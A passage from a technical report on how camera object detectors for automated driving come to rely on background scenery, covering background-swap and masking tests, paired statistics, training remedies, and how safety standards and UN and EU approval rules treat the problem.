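**Minimal subsets.** The stop-sign check that MIT EECS suggests is best used to find cues the detector may rely on, because a subset of pixels can be sufficient for a detection without being necessary. If the subset shows a tree branch, the team can mask the branch in the full image and then show the detector branches without signs. MIT EECS also mentions a particular time of day as a cue. This is harder to recognise in a handful of pixels, so the team should also sort the detector's errors by the hour of recording.

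### Controls

To measure how much the editing itself affects detection, a team can paste each object back into its own scene, with the same cutting and blending as in the background swap. Suppose a detector finds 1,900 of 2,000 objects in the original images, 1,880 after they are pasted back and 1,832 on new backgrounds. The editing accounts for a net loss of 20 detections, and the new backgrounds account for a further 48. This control is an inference. The same-class backgrounds in *Noise or Signal* serve a similar purpose, but they still change the scene.

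The object should also be lit from the same side as the new scene, and its brightness, sharpness and scale should match its surroundings. Perspective gives a check on size. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, the roof of a car 1.5 metres tall should reach the horizon at any distance. If the roof of that car ends well below the horizon, the pasted car is too small for its position, and a detector may miss it for that reason. Varying the quality of the blending, as Zlotnikov and colleagues did, shows whether the result depends on it.

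The control for a masking test is a mask of the same area in a random place. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* shows why this is necessary. A ResNet-50 soon changed its predictions even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first. When they blacked out a random half of each image, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", presumably because the black squares resembled those patterns. If masking the sky causes a detector to lose 9% of the traffic lights and equal masks elsewhere cause it to lose 7%, the sky itself accounts for only about 2 percentage points. The random mask should also be about as far from the object as the sky is, since a mask that touches the object can damage its outline. With a vision transformer, dropping the masked patches from the input largely avoids the bias from blacked-out patches.

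The team should confirm any weakness found in edited images by testing on unedited ones. If a detector misses traffic lights pasted in front of brick but finds real ones there, the team should suspect the editing first. Zlotnikov and colleagues ran this kind of check on ordinary COCO photographs.

### Counting changes within pairs

Because each swapped image has a partner, the team can count how many detections changed. The table continues the example of 2,000 objects, with the pasted-back version as the baseline.

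| | Found on new background | Missed on new background |
|---|---|---|
| Found in own scene | 1,820 | 60 |
| Missed in own scene | 12 | 108 |

The detector lost 60 objects and gained 12, a net loss of 48 in 2,000, or 2.4 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether such a difference could be chance. It uses only the pairs that changed:

(60 − 12)² / (60 + 12) = 32

If the new background made no difference, losses and gains would be equally likely, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A value of 32 is therefore very strong evidence of an effect. The statistic is a poor measure of the effect's size, so the team should also report the 2.4-point difference with its 95% confidence interval, here about 1.6 to 3.2.

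The formula is an approximation that is less accurate when few pairs change. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found that the usual exact version of the test is too cautious and that a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, performs well. With 9 detections lost and 2 gained, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.065 and the mid-p test gives 0.039, so only the mid-p result would count as an effect at the usual threshold of 0.05.

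### Why frames from one street count for less

McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Fifty images of one street aren't, because they share the same buildings, trees and light. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, a medical study in which each pair of people answered several questions, faced the same problem and used an adjusted test by Durkalski and colleagues. For a driving test, let b be the detections lost at location k, c the detections gained there and n the number of pairs:

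χ² = [Σ (b_k − c_k) / n_k]² / Σ [(b_k − c_k) / n_k]²

If the 2,000 pairs come from 40 streets with 50 pairs each, the ordinary test gives 32 however the losses are distributed among the streets, but the adjusted test's result depends on that distribution.

| Where the 60 losses and 12 gains occur | Ordinary test | Adjusted test |
|---|---|---|
| Every street has one or two losses; 12 of those with two also have one gain | 32 | 36 |
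| One street has 48 losses; 24 others have one loss or one gain each | 32 | 0.99 |

The second row gives no good evidence that the detector would do worse on new backgrounds in streets outside the sample. But the detector lost 48 of 50 objects on one street, which is a more serious safety problem than a small loss everywhere. The team should treat that street as a failure in its own right and look for other streets with the same kind of background.

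Independence matters just as much when a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 3,000 trials, the limit is about 0.1% with no failures and about 0.16% with one.

Suppose that the 3,000 trials are frames from 30 streets, and that all the frames from a street succeed or fail together. The test then has only 30 independent trials, and the limit is about 10%. Real frames fall between these extremes, so the team has to estimate how strongly they are correlated. Poh and colleagues did this by bootstrapping whole drives. They drew drives at random from their data, with replacement, and recalculated the scores, doing this 2,000 times to see how much the results varied.

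*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to testing language models, found that standard errors can be more than three times as large when they account for groups of related questions. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having a ninth as much data. The guide recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions. A driving report should likewise give the number of locations and drives as well as the number of frames.

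### Reporting by class, distance and setting

Abrecht and colleagues argue that average scores are not enough for safety and recommend separate results for subsets of the data. They also note that nearby objects usually matter more than distant ones. The following invented results for two versions of a traffic-light detector show what an average can hide.

| Setting | Lights | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
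|---|---|---|---|
| Open sky | 1,600 | 64 (4.0%) | 24 (1.5%) |
| Building behind | 340 | 17 (5.0%) | 12 (3.5%) |
| Under a bridge | 60 | 6 (10.0%) | 24 (40.0%) |
| All | 2,000 | 87 (4.4%) | 60 (3.0%) |

The new version misses fewer lights overall but four times as many under bridges. The test included only 60 lights under bridges, so the miss rate there is uncertain (the 95% interval is roughly 29 to 53%), but even 29% would be alarming.

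Standard summary scores can also hide differences between detectors. Zlotnikov and colleagues compared five detectors that all lost nearly the same share of their mean average precision, about 50%, on a benchmark of unusual images. When the researchers made their own changes to the context, the rise in missed objects ranged from 24% to 72%. A report should therefore list missed and false detections separately for each group.

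Dividing the results into too many groups creates false alarms. Five classes, four distances and ten settings make 200 groups, and if each is tested at the 5% level, about ten would look bad by chance. The team should name the most safety-relevant groups before the test and recheck any other suspicious group on new images.

### From a hazard to a pass mark

A pass mark should be based on how much harm the system may cause. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) works through an aviation example in which a camera system has to warn pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

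The system has time to examine 12 images of the sign, and it confirms the sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection. It therefore fails if 7 or more of the 12 images are misses. If each image is a miss with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of failure is:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 12 images. The result reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires p to be at most 0.1, which gives about 0.5 failures in 10,000.

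Pai also calculates how many images a test needs, using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured error rate is likely to be from the true one:

η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The test needs at least 26,393 independent images for the probability δ of a measurement error larger than the tolerance ε to be 0.001. Here ε is 0.012, half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124. Checking the safety target directly would take about 15,000 independent taxi operations without a failure.

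The method gives developers a clear number to meet, but it assumes that misses are independent, and the background can make them correlated. Suppose, as in the earlier example of correlated misses, that 1% of encounters have a background that raises the miss rate to 90% per image, and that the average miss rate is still 10%. The detector would meet the requirement of 0.1, yet the system would fail in about 1% of encounters, which is 50 times the allowed rate, and nearly all the failures would occur against that background.

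An autonomous-driving team could adapt the method by applying the limit to each group of backgrounds as well as to the average. It should also count whole encounters rather than frames, because a vehicle that misses an obstacle throughout one approach has failed once. For each type of object, the team can use speed and braking distance to calculate how long a miss may last before it becomes dangerous, and make that the limit. A red light needs a much stricter limit than a wildlife warning. These adaptations are inferences, and no published experiment seems to have tested them for background dependence.

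### Simulation and track tests

Simulation can show how the vehicle would respond to the detector errors found in image tests. The team can take patterns of misses from the swap test, such as a light that goes undetected for two seconds in front of a dark building, and feed them into a simulated drive with the real tracker and planner. It can then lengthen the miss step by step until the car no longer stops in time. The simulated images don't need to be realistic, because the errors come from the earlier tests.

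If the simulator also renders the camera images, the team has to check them against real ones, for example by recreating a few recorded scenes and comparing the detector's scores on the real and simulated versions. Agreement on ordinary scenes is not enough, because the simulator may still render rare skies or glass fronts badly.

A test track adds the real camera with its lens, exposure control and image processing. A team could place a portable traffic light against three backgrounds in turn (open sky, a dark panel and a pale panel) and drive towards it at the same speed and time of day for each. It should repeat the runs with the backgrounds in a different order, so that changes in daylight aren't mistaken for an effect of the background. A track offers only a few backgrounds, so it is better for confirming a suspected failure than for finding new ones.

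### After each update

A team should repeat all the tests whenever it retrains the model, even if the design and training data stay the same. Abrecht and colleagues warn that two implementations can perform equally well on their loss functions yet have completely different weaknesses, so passing the sky test is evidence only about the trained copy that was tested. The team can use McNemar's test to compare the old and new versions on the same images. It should also check each group separately, because an update can improve traffic light detection overall but make it worse under bridges.

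Abrecht and colleagues point out that information leaks from a withheld test set when developers evaluate one model after another on it. If developers keep the version that does best on a particular set of brick walls, its score will overstate how well it performs on brick walls in general. The team should therefore reserve some locations and backgrounds for the final decision and replace them from time to time.

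### Monitoring in service

Backgrounds also change after deployment. Trees lose their leaves, buildings get new facades and cameras age. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters as an unforeseen type of road user that many datasets lack. They recommend monitoring vehicles in the field to find conditions that the original specification left out.

Monitoring for background dependence should group errors by location, because a background that causes errors stays in one place. Vehicles could report each time they pass a mapped traffic light without detecting it. If the normal miss rate is 1% per pass and the operator reviews 20 passes of each light, investigating every light with three or more misses would flag about 100 of every 100,000 normal lights by chance. Raising the threshold to six misses would flag almost none.

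This calculation again assumes that the misses are independent. Twenty passes on one foggy morning could all fail for the same reason, so the operator should spread the passes over different days and hours. If vehicles miss one light only at sunset and another all day, the causes probably differ, and the operator can send images of both lights to the test team for masking and swap tests.

Comparisons with a map can't reveal missed pedestrians, animals or temporary signs. The operator has to look for other evidence of these misses, such as an obstacle that lidar detected and the camera did not, an unusually late detection, or repeated braking by drivers at the same spot. Some misses leave no such evidence, because the vehicle passes without incident and no other sensor records the object. To estimate how many misses go unnoticed this way, the operator can have people label a random sample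 of the recorded video, including drives on which nothing seemed to go wrong.

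## Can training remove the dependence?

Training can weaken a network's dependence on the background, but the largest gains described here come from classifiers tested on artificial pictures or from a detector that received information no car would have.

### Averaging networks and dropping pixels

Carter and colleagues tried two general remedies on CIFAR-10. The first, ensembling, averages the raw class scores of five copies of a network trained from different random starting values. Pixels that are sufficient for one copy are rarely sufficient for another, so the average should stay confident only if several copies detect evidence. The second, input dropout, sets a random fifth of the pixels to zero in training and in use, which should disrupt patterns that depend on a few particular pixels. The table gives ResNet18's accuracy in percent.

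| | CIFAR-10 test images | Corrupted images | Newly collected photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.2 | 75.1 | 88.9 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.1 | 77.0 | 90.3 |
| Input dropout | 94.2 | 80.4 | 86.3 |

Dropout helped most on the corrupted images, whose faults include noise and blur. Missing pixels are a kind of noise, so this gain is weak evidence that dropout reduces reliance on backgrounds. On the new, uncorrupted photographs, dropout lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, and by 5.2 points for VGG16. It would also remove about 20 of the 100 pixels that make up a distant traffic sign in every frame. The ensemble did better on all three sets, but it needs five times the computation.

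Both remedies enlarged the average sufficient input subset (SIS), which Carter and colleagues took as a sign of less overinterpretation. This is weak evidence, because rescaling a network's confidence also enlarged its subsets without changing any of its answers. Also, if five networks each rely on a different patch of sky, their ensemble may need all five patches, which would make its SIS larger but still sky. Masking the sky would be a better check.

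Training against adversarial attacks doesn't solve the problem either. Carter and colleagues found signs of overinterpretation in a network trained that way.

### Erasing objects from training images

Shetty and colleagues also ran their object-erasing program on training photographs and added the results to the originals, so that the segmentation model would see roads without cars. The results depended heavily on which objects were erased. Erasing objects at random lowered the overall score on ADE20K from 0.377 to 0.320, because the program could not convincingly fill the space left by a bed or a mountain. The best version, which mostly erased objects the model already segmented easily and penalised the model for still reporting them, scored 0.385.

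With this version, erasing another object affected the road in 9% of cases instead of 21%, and the sidewalk in 14% instead of 22%. But the same program filled the gaps in the training and test pictures, so the model may partly have learned to cope with painted patches. Unedited street photographs are a fairer test:

| | Original model | Trained with erased objects |
|---|---|---|
| Road, no cars in image | 0.68 | 0.72 |
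| Sidewalk, no cars in image | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Road, cars in image | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sidewalk, cars in image | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The model improved on streets without cars and got slightly worse at sidewalks with cars.

For image classifiers, the team also tried a direct penalty:

penalty = max(0, score without the object − lowest score with the object but without one of its neighbours)

The desk picture's "keyboard" score was 4.67 with the keyboard erased and 1.99 with only the monitors erased, although it should be higher when the keyboard is visible. If 1.99 was the lowest score with the keyboard still visible, the penalty is the difference, 2.68, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order. Training with this penalty cut the share of such errors from 34% to 25%, while simply adding edited pictures cut it only to 32%. However, the method that does best on edited images isn't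 always the best on real ones. On real photographs of objects in unusual settings, simply adding edited pictures gave a mean average precision of 0.54, against 0.52 with the penalty and 0.50 with neither method. The penalty did better when the team trained only on pictures with several objects.

Object removal helped most when the training data lacked counterexamples. In a smaller experiment with only roads, sidewalks and cars, Shetty and colleagues trained on images that contained at least two of these classes. Adding edited images raised the score on single-class images from 0.520 to 0.646. When the training set already included single-class images, adding edited images raised that score by only 0.005 and lowered the score over all test images from 0.774 to 0.742.

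### Changing the context of a detector's training images

Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained five versions of one detector, YOLO26M, on about 118,000 COCO photographs plus 11,000 edited ones. Each version used a single kind of edit, such as a new background or a shrunken, enlarged, rotated or shifted object. They report that, on 990 photographs kept out of training, these versions missed 8.9 to 21.1% fewer objects than a version trained without edited photographs.

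Those 990 photographs were unedited, so the figure measures ordinary performance, not resistance to a change of background. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In every row of the results, the number of misses per image and the average precision add up to exactly 1, so the first number appears to be calculated from the second rather than counted separately. Average precision rose from 0.877 to between 0.888 and 0.903. The detectors also made 22 to 36% more predictions, but the results don't include how many of these were false, and in a car some of them could be phantom obstacles.

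It is also unclear whether the gain came from learning to ignore context. Shrinking objects reduced the reported misses more than swapping backgrounds did (21.1% against 17.7%), even though a shrunken object stays in its original scene.

Training on swapped backgrounds made the detector only slightly more resistant to new backgrounds. Its score rose from 0.346 to 0.385, where 1 means no loss of average precision after the edit. Zlotnikov and colleagues also report that this training carried over best to the other kinds of edit, with a gain of 11.3 points. But they averaged the trained detector's score over four edits and the baseline's over five, including the background swap, which is by far the hardest. Over the same four edits, the score rose from 0.872 to 0.880.

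### Keeping object and background apart inside the network

Mask pooling changes the network instead of the images. Ordinary max pooling passes on the largest value in a small window, here 3 by 3. If eight of the nine positions belong to a car and one to the road, the road's value goes through whenever it is the largest. In the version of mask pooling that Son and colleagues proposed in 2025, the layer receives an outline of every object. It counts the object and background positions in the window and averages only the larger group, which in this example is the eight car values.

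Mask pooling raised the ResNet-50 detector's mAP50 from 43.1 to 59.8 on Cityscapes objects with random backgrounds, and from 44.7 to 59.8 on unedited images from KITTI, which the detector had not trained on. With a smaller network, EfficientNet-B0, mAP50 on the random backgrounds rose from 9.2 to 43.8.

The detector received the true outlines during the test as well as in training, so these numbers come from a system that could not run in a car. The outlines show where the objects are, including those the plain detector misses, and this alone could raise the score. A fairer comparison would give the plain detector the same outlines as an extra input, but Son and colleagues don't report one.

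A car would have to draw the outlines itself, and it would make mistakes. Son and colleagues enlarged or shrank the outlines to see how much accuracy mattered:

| Outlines given to the detector | mAP50 on ordinary Cityscapes images |
|---|---|
| None (plain detector) | 65.4 |
| True outlines | 73.6 |
| About 10% too large | 65.6 |
| About 10% too small | 64.0 |
| About 20% too large | 53.8 |
| About 20% too small | 49.0 |

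An error of 10% removes the benefit, and an error of 20% leaves the detector much worse than the plain one. The test was also mild in that every object kept some outline. A real segmentation model would miss some objects entirely, and if it relied on the background, it would tend to miss them in the same unusual places as the detector. Son and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem and leave it to later work. Training with imperfect outlines might make the detector more tolerant of errors.

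Even true outlines did not fully isolate the objects from the background. When Son and colleagues scaled the background features in foggy, computer-generated KITTI scenes, the mask-pooling detector's score still ranged from 43.9 to 73.5.

### Swapping backgrounds automatically

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* describes a way to make training images with swapped backgrounds without outlining every object by hand. In a few hundred pictures, a person marks which squares of a 16 by 16 grid contain the object. A small network learns from these marks to separate object from background in the rest of the training set. An inpainting program fills the gaps left by the objects, and the training program then pastes each object, slightly turned, moved or resized, onto a randomly chosen background. Marking 287 images from a set of bird pictures took one person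 a little over four hours.

The paper also introduces Spurious Vehicles, a benchmark of 4,096 computer-generated pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. Each type of vehicle appears in only two of the settings in training and only in the other two in the test. An ordinary network classified 37.9% of the test pictures correctly overall, and 9.5% in its worst combination of vehicle and setting. Guessing would give 25%. Background swapping raised the network's figures to 95.3% and 87.2%. Heavier general-purpose augmentation, which blends pictures together and changes their colours, lowered the ordinary network's overall accuracy to 11.8%.

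This is strong evidence that swapping can break a link between vehicle and scenery even when the training data contain no exceptions to it. When the data did contain exceptions, swapping sometimes didn't help. In one of the easier tests with dog pictures, worst-group accuracy was 88.9% with swapping and 89.1% without it.

The benchmark is still far from a driving task. Each picture has one main vehicle, framed consistently, and the network only has to name its type, not find it among other road users. No test picture shows a vehicle in its usual setting, so the results don't measure how much accuracy the method loses there.

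The program also pastes without accounting for geometry, and the paper warns that unrealistic composites could cause unexpected failures in safety-critical uses. A detector that judges distance would be especially vulnerable, because an object's size and where it touches the road are real evidence of its distance.

### Two answers, one with context and one without

A system can also keep the context but hold it apart from the object. In the method of Janouskova and colleagues, a general-purpose detector proposes boxes, each with an objectness score w. A classifier then labels every cropped box and the full image, with confidence p. The method picks the crop with the highest w × p and uses its label if

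w_crop × p_crop > w_max × p_full

where w_max is the highest objectness score in the image. Otherwise it uses the label for the full image. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test images and model | Full image | Crop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation, ConvNeXt | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| ImageNet validation, SigLIP2 | 82.1 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Animals in rare settings, ConvNeXt | 71.6 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
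| Fungi, ConvNeXt* | 47.6 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| Dogs with switched backgrounds, ConvNeXt* | 37.9 | 94.3 | 83.0 |

*For the crops, these rows use a version trained on crops.

In the first four rows, the combination does at least as well as the better of its two parts. Fungi grow in particular surroundings, so cropping their images removes useful evidence, which the combination restores. With the dogs, the background was misleading, and the combination scored 11 points lower than the crop alone.

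The rule is probably the reason, because when the chosen crop also has the highest objectness score, the weights cancel and the rule selects the answer with the higher confidence. A full-image classifier with 95% confidence based on the scenery then overrides a crop classifier with 80% confidence based on the object. Overinterpretation produces this kind of misplaced confidence, so the rule's safety depends on how reliable the confidence scores are.

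In a car, a sign classifier could label both a tight and a wide crop of each sign. That might correct misread signs, but it couldn't recover a sign that the detector missed. Janouskova and colleagues, who did not test their method on driving data, likewise found that its main limit was locating the object.

### How much context to give up

Breaking the link between object and background makes a network safer in unusual places and less well informed in usual ones. But a developer can weaken the link without removing it. Take the distant signs from the earlier worked example, nine in ten of which stood in their usual setting, and suppose that the developer gives a share of the training images a random setting. If the network learns the odds in its training data, the weight it puts on the background falls as that share grows:

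| Training images with a random setting | Odds from the background | "Wildlife" for a distant wildlife sign in a town | The same sign on a rural road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 | 18% | 95% |
| 9% | 6.4 to 1 | 24% | 93% |
| Half | 2.3 to 1 | 46% | 82% |
| All | 1 to 1 | 67% | 67% |

This calculation is idealised, and real networks may give the background more weight than the odds justify. But it suggests why adding 9% of edited images, as Zlotnikov and colleagues did, might change a detector's behaviour only slightly. The right share of edited images depends on how common the unusual settings are and how much harm an error does there. A developer might accept recognising red lights later against open sky in exchange for missing fewer of them in front of buildings.

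### Training on the edits used for testing

If a developer trains and tests on the same kind of edit, the test score can improve more than the driving does. In Zlotnikov and colleagues' experiment, training on rotated objects raised the score on rotated objects from 0.594 to 0.823, while no other kind of training raised it above 0.655. They used different photographs for training and testing, but edited both sets with the same program.

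If every patch pasted into the training images contains an object, a detector can learn to treat a cut edge as a sign of an object. It would then find pasted objects on any new background in a swap test, but lose that advantage on the road, where nothing has a cut edge. A team can check for this by using the same program to paste pieces of wall or road into street scenes. If the detector reports objects there, it has learned to rely on the edge. Adding such empty patches to the training images, without an object label, should make the edge useless as a cue.

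The final test should also use a different cutting and blending method from the one used in training. If the score rises on edited images but not on unedited images of objects in rare settings, the network has probably learned to handle the editing.

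## What do safety standards and approval rules ask for?

Safety standards and approval rules mostly cover background dependence implicitly. To meet them, a manufacturer has to show that its vehicle is safe throughout its operational design domain (ODD), but it can largely decide how to test the camera model. Standards are voluntary unless a law, an approval authority or a customer's contract requires them. Approval rules are binding, but the most important new one was not yet in force in early December 2026.

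### Five standards

ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. It applies, for example, when a memory error corrupts the weights of a sign classifier. A classifier that runs as its developers built it but misreads a sign because of the trees behind it has not malfunctioned in this sense.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It addresses hazards that arise without a fault, either because the specification left something out or because the system performs too poorly in some conditions.

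*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that these two standards are insufficient for Levels 3 to 5, where the system does all the driving while switched on. The paper adds UL 4600, a standard for writing safety cases, and ISO/TS 5083, which covers the design and validation of automated driving systems. ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, applies it to a machine-learning object detector, the kind of component in which background dependence could arise.

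| Standard | What it asks of data and perception tests | Background dependence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Evidence that hardware and software work as specified | Outside its scope unless a fault causes it |
| ISO 21448 | A search for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, and tests under those conditions | Implied, because scenery can be such a condition |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for datasets and models, with evidence for each | Implied by the need for data that represent the ODD |
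| ISO/TS 5083 | Verification and validation of the driving system across its ODD | Implied by the range of scenes in the ODD |
| UL 4600 | A safety case that also covers machine learning and its training data | Implied by the need to argue that the training data are adequate |

ISO 21448 only implies that teams should test for reliance on background pixels, so whether they do depends on the engineers applying it. A team could follow the standard conscientiously and list rain, glare and worn paint as triggering conditions, but never consider ordinary scenery such as a brick wall. The overinterpretation study is a reason to add such scenery to the list.

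### A background-dependent sign reader under ISO 21448

Suppose an automated car has a camera that reads speed limit signs. In its training images, most 30 km/h signs stood among houses and most 80 km/h signs among trees. Under ISO 21448, the team could record the problem like this:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Insufficiency | The classifier gives trees too much weight when it distinguishes 30 from 80 |
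| Triggering condition | A 30 km/h sign with dense trees behind it and no houses in view |
| Hazard | The car enters a village at 80 km/h |
| Measures | Add training images of 30 km/h signs among trees; compare each reading with the map; use the lower limit when they disagree |
| Remaining risk | Temporary 30 km/h signs on wooded roads, which the map doesn't show |

The first entry can be an insufficiency of specification or of performance. The specification is incomplete if it doesn't require the classifier to read signs against every background in the ODD. If it does require this and the classifier can't do it, the classifier's performance is insufficient. Only retraining the network would leave an incomplete specification unchanged, and the next version could have the same problem with a different background.

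The team can estimate the remaining risk by multiplying three numbers:

hazardous events per km = triggering conditions per km × probability of a misreading × probability that nothing corrects it

If the car meets one such sign every 1,000 km, misreads 20% of them and the map corrects 95% of the misreadings, it will have one hazardous event per 100,000 km. A fleet that drives 10 million km a year would have about 100. Retraining that cut the misreading rate to 2% would reduce this to about 10. But the errors that the map can't correct would mostly involve temporary signs, so the remaining events would happen mainly at roadworks, where people may be standing on the road.

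ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the team knows about them. The wooded sign starts out hazardous and unknown. The team has to find the problem before reducing the risk, and ordinary test driving may not reveal it. On a 5,000 km drive, the car would meet about five such signs, and the chance of reading all five correctly is 0.8^5, or 33%. A deliberate search through backgrounds is more likely to find the problem.

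### Where the evidence goes in a safety case

A safety case starts from a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. "The car obeys speed limits throughout its ODD" might lead to "the sign reader misreads at most a stated share of signs", and then to "this limit holds for every type of background in the ODD". Results from background-swap tests would support the last claim. If the safety case doesn't include that claim, an assessor may see an excellent average and have no reason to ask how well the sign reader works against a particular background, such as trees.

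Gauerhof and colleagues argue that performance is only one aspect of a machine-learning component's safety, and that explicit safety requirements should determine how developers train and verify the component, including which data they use.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, can be used to build this part of the safety case. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a piece of the argument. AMLAS doesn't prescribe particular tests for background dependence, so the right-hand column applies the method to this problem.

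| AMLAS stage | Main task | Evidence about the background |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Define the component's role in the vehicle's safety | What happens if scenery makes the component miss or invent an object |
| Safety requirements | Turn the vehicle's safety needs into requirements for the model | A limit on errors for each type of background |
| Data management | Specify and collect the data | Counts of each object class against each background |
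| Model learning | Train and choose a model | Masking results for the candidate models |
| Model verification | Test the model on data its developers have not used | Swap tests, real images of rare pairings and held-out locations |
| Deployment | Integrate the model and check the whole system | Whether tracking, radar and maps correct the errors, and how the operator monitors them |

The requirements stage matters most for background dependence, because later stages test what it specifies. Under AMLAS, data should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A dataset can be balanced by class, with equal numbers of 30 and 80 km/h signs, but still have nearly all its 30 km/h signs among houses. The data requirements therefore have to cover combinations of class and background.

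In 2022, Markus Borg and colleagues published a complete AMLAS safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. SMIRK uses radar to find an object and a camera with a neural network to decide whether it is a pedestrian. The safety case and the software are open, which is rare because manufacturers keep most of this evidence confidential.

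SMIRK's requirements limit missed pedestrians in runs of consecutive frames as well as on average, which helps with the correlated errors that a background can cause. But the limit on runs is still averaged over all runs, so all the permitted failures could occur against one background unless the limit also applies to each background separately.

The safety case also requires SMIRK to reject input that doesn't resemble its training data. This could prevent some phantom detections in unfamiliar scenes. It gives less protection when a detector falsely reports an object in a familiar scene, such as a traffic light in an ordinary sky, because the scene resembles the training data. Rejecting an input also doesn't protect a pedestrian who is really there. With an assistance system like SMIRK, the driver can still brake, but a driverless car would need some other response.

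For background dependence, SMIRK is mainly useful as a template. Borg and colleagues deliberately chose a minimal ODD in a simulator, so their safety case covers little variety in scenery. Extending it to real towns would require a new list of backgrounds at the requirements stage and new data to match. If the developers only added town images to the test set, the safety case would still lack a claim about what happens when the background changes.

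### What benchmark accuracy can support

Benchmark accuracy is evidence of how well a network performs on images from the same distribution as the benchmark. A certifier should not assume the same accuracy on other images, because a network that overinterprets may have relied on cues that those images lack.

A simple bound shows how much the benchmark leaves open. Let e be a detector's miss rate on the backgrounds in the test, and q the share of objects on the road whose backgrounds the test left out. If the miss rate on the tested backgrounds stays the same on the road, the overall miss rate lies between two limits:

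(1 − q) × e ≤ miss rate on the road ≤ (1 − q) × e + q

If the benchmark rate e is 1% and the share of objects the test left out, q, is 2%, the true rate is between 0.98% and 2.98%. It could therefore be almost three times the benchmark rate. A larger benchmark with the same backgrounds would measure e more precisely but leave this range almost unchanged.

Each safety-relevant background needs its own limit on the miss rate. If a safety case requires only an overall miss rate below 1.5%, a detector could meet it while missing almost 26% of objects on the untested backgrounds, since 0.98% + 0.02 × 26% = 1.5%. But a car that missed a quarter of the red lights under railway bridges would not be safe there.

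The same reasoning applies to cross-validation and to a long test drive through familiar districts.

### The UN rules for automated driving

The UN adopted its first general rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. They come in two versions with similar technical content, because countries approve vehicles in different ways. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is a template, and each country decides whether and how to turn it into national law.

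The draft UN Regulation, No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object. If no more than a fifth object, it takes effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027, except in countries that object or choose not to apply it yet. Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States, already established the template, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, by consensus on 24 June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page from a tracker of UN vehicle rules. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

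Both versions cover systems that perform the whole driving task within an ODD, not ordinary driver assistance. The manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech describes a combination of a safety management system, a safety case, simulation, track tests and road tests. Authorities review the safety case and audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report significant safety events.

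This approach implicitly covers background dependence. The system must avoid collisions with safety-relevant objects and obey traffic laws, and a dark building behind a traffic light is clearly foreseeable. But the rules give manufacturers a lot of freedom in how they show that a system meets these requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces a meeting report in which a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer could therefore present only average scores instead of strong evidence on backgrounds, and whether an authority noticed the difference would depend on its assessors.

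Guidance could make approval decisions more consistent. The UN's vehicle forum plans to consider a guidance and interpretation document for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Naming scenery in that document would fit these rules, because an annex to the draft regulation already lists animal behaviour as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

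### The European Union

European Union Regulation 2022/1426 is already binding, but it covers only fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer needs approval for the driving system, and the assessment includes the safety concept, tests and an audit of safety management. Approval therefore depends on how the vehicle behaves across its operational design domain (ODD). The regulation covers reliance on background pixels only by implication.

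The regulation gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours. A manufacturer could hardly prove this before launch through driving alone. By the 3/n limit for tests without failures, it would need about 30 million hours without a death to support the target with 95% confidence, which would take a fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night more than three years. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from simulation and tests of individual functions, so it is important that those tests include difficult backgrounds.

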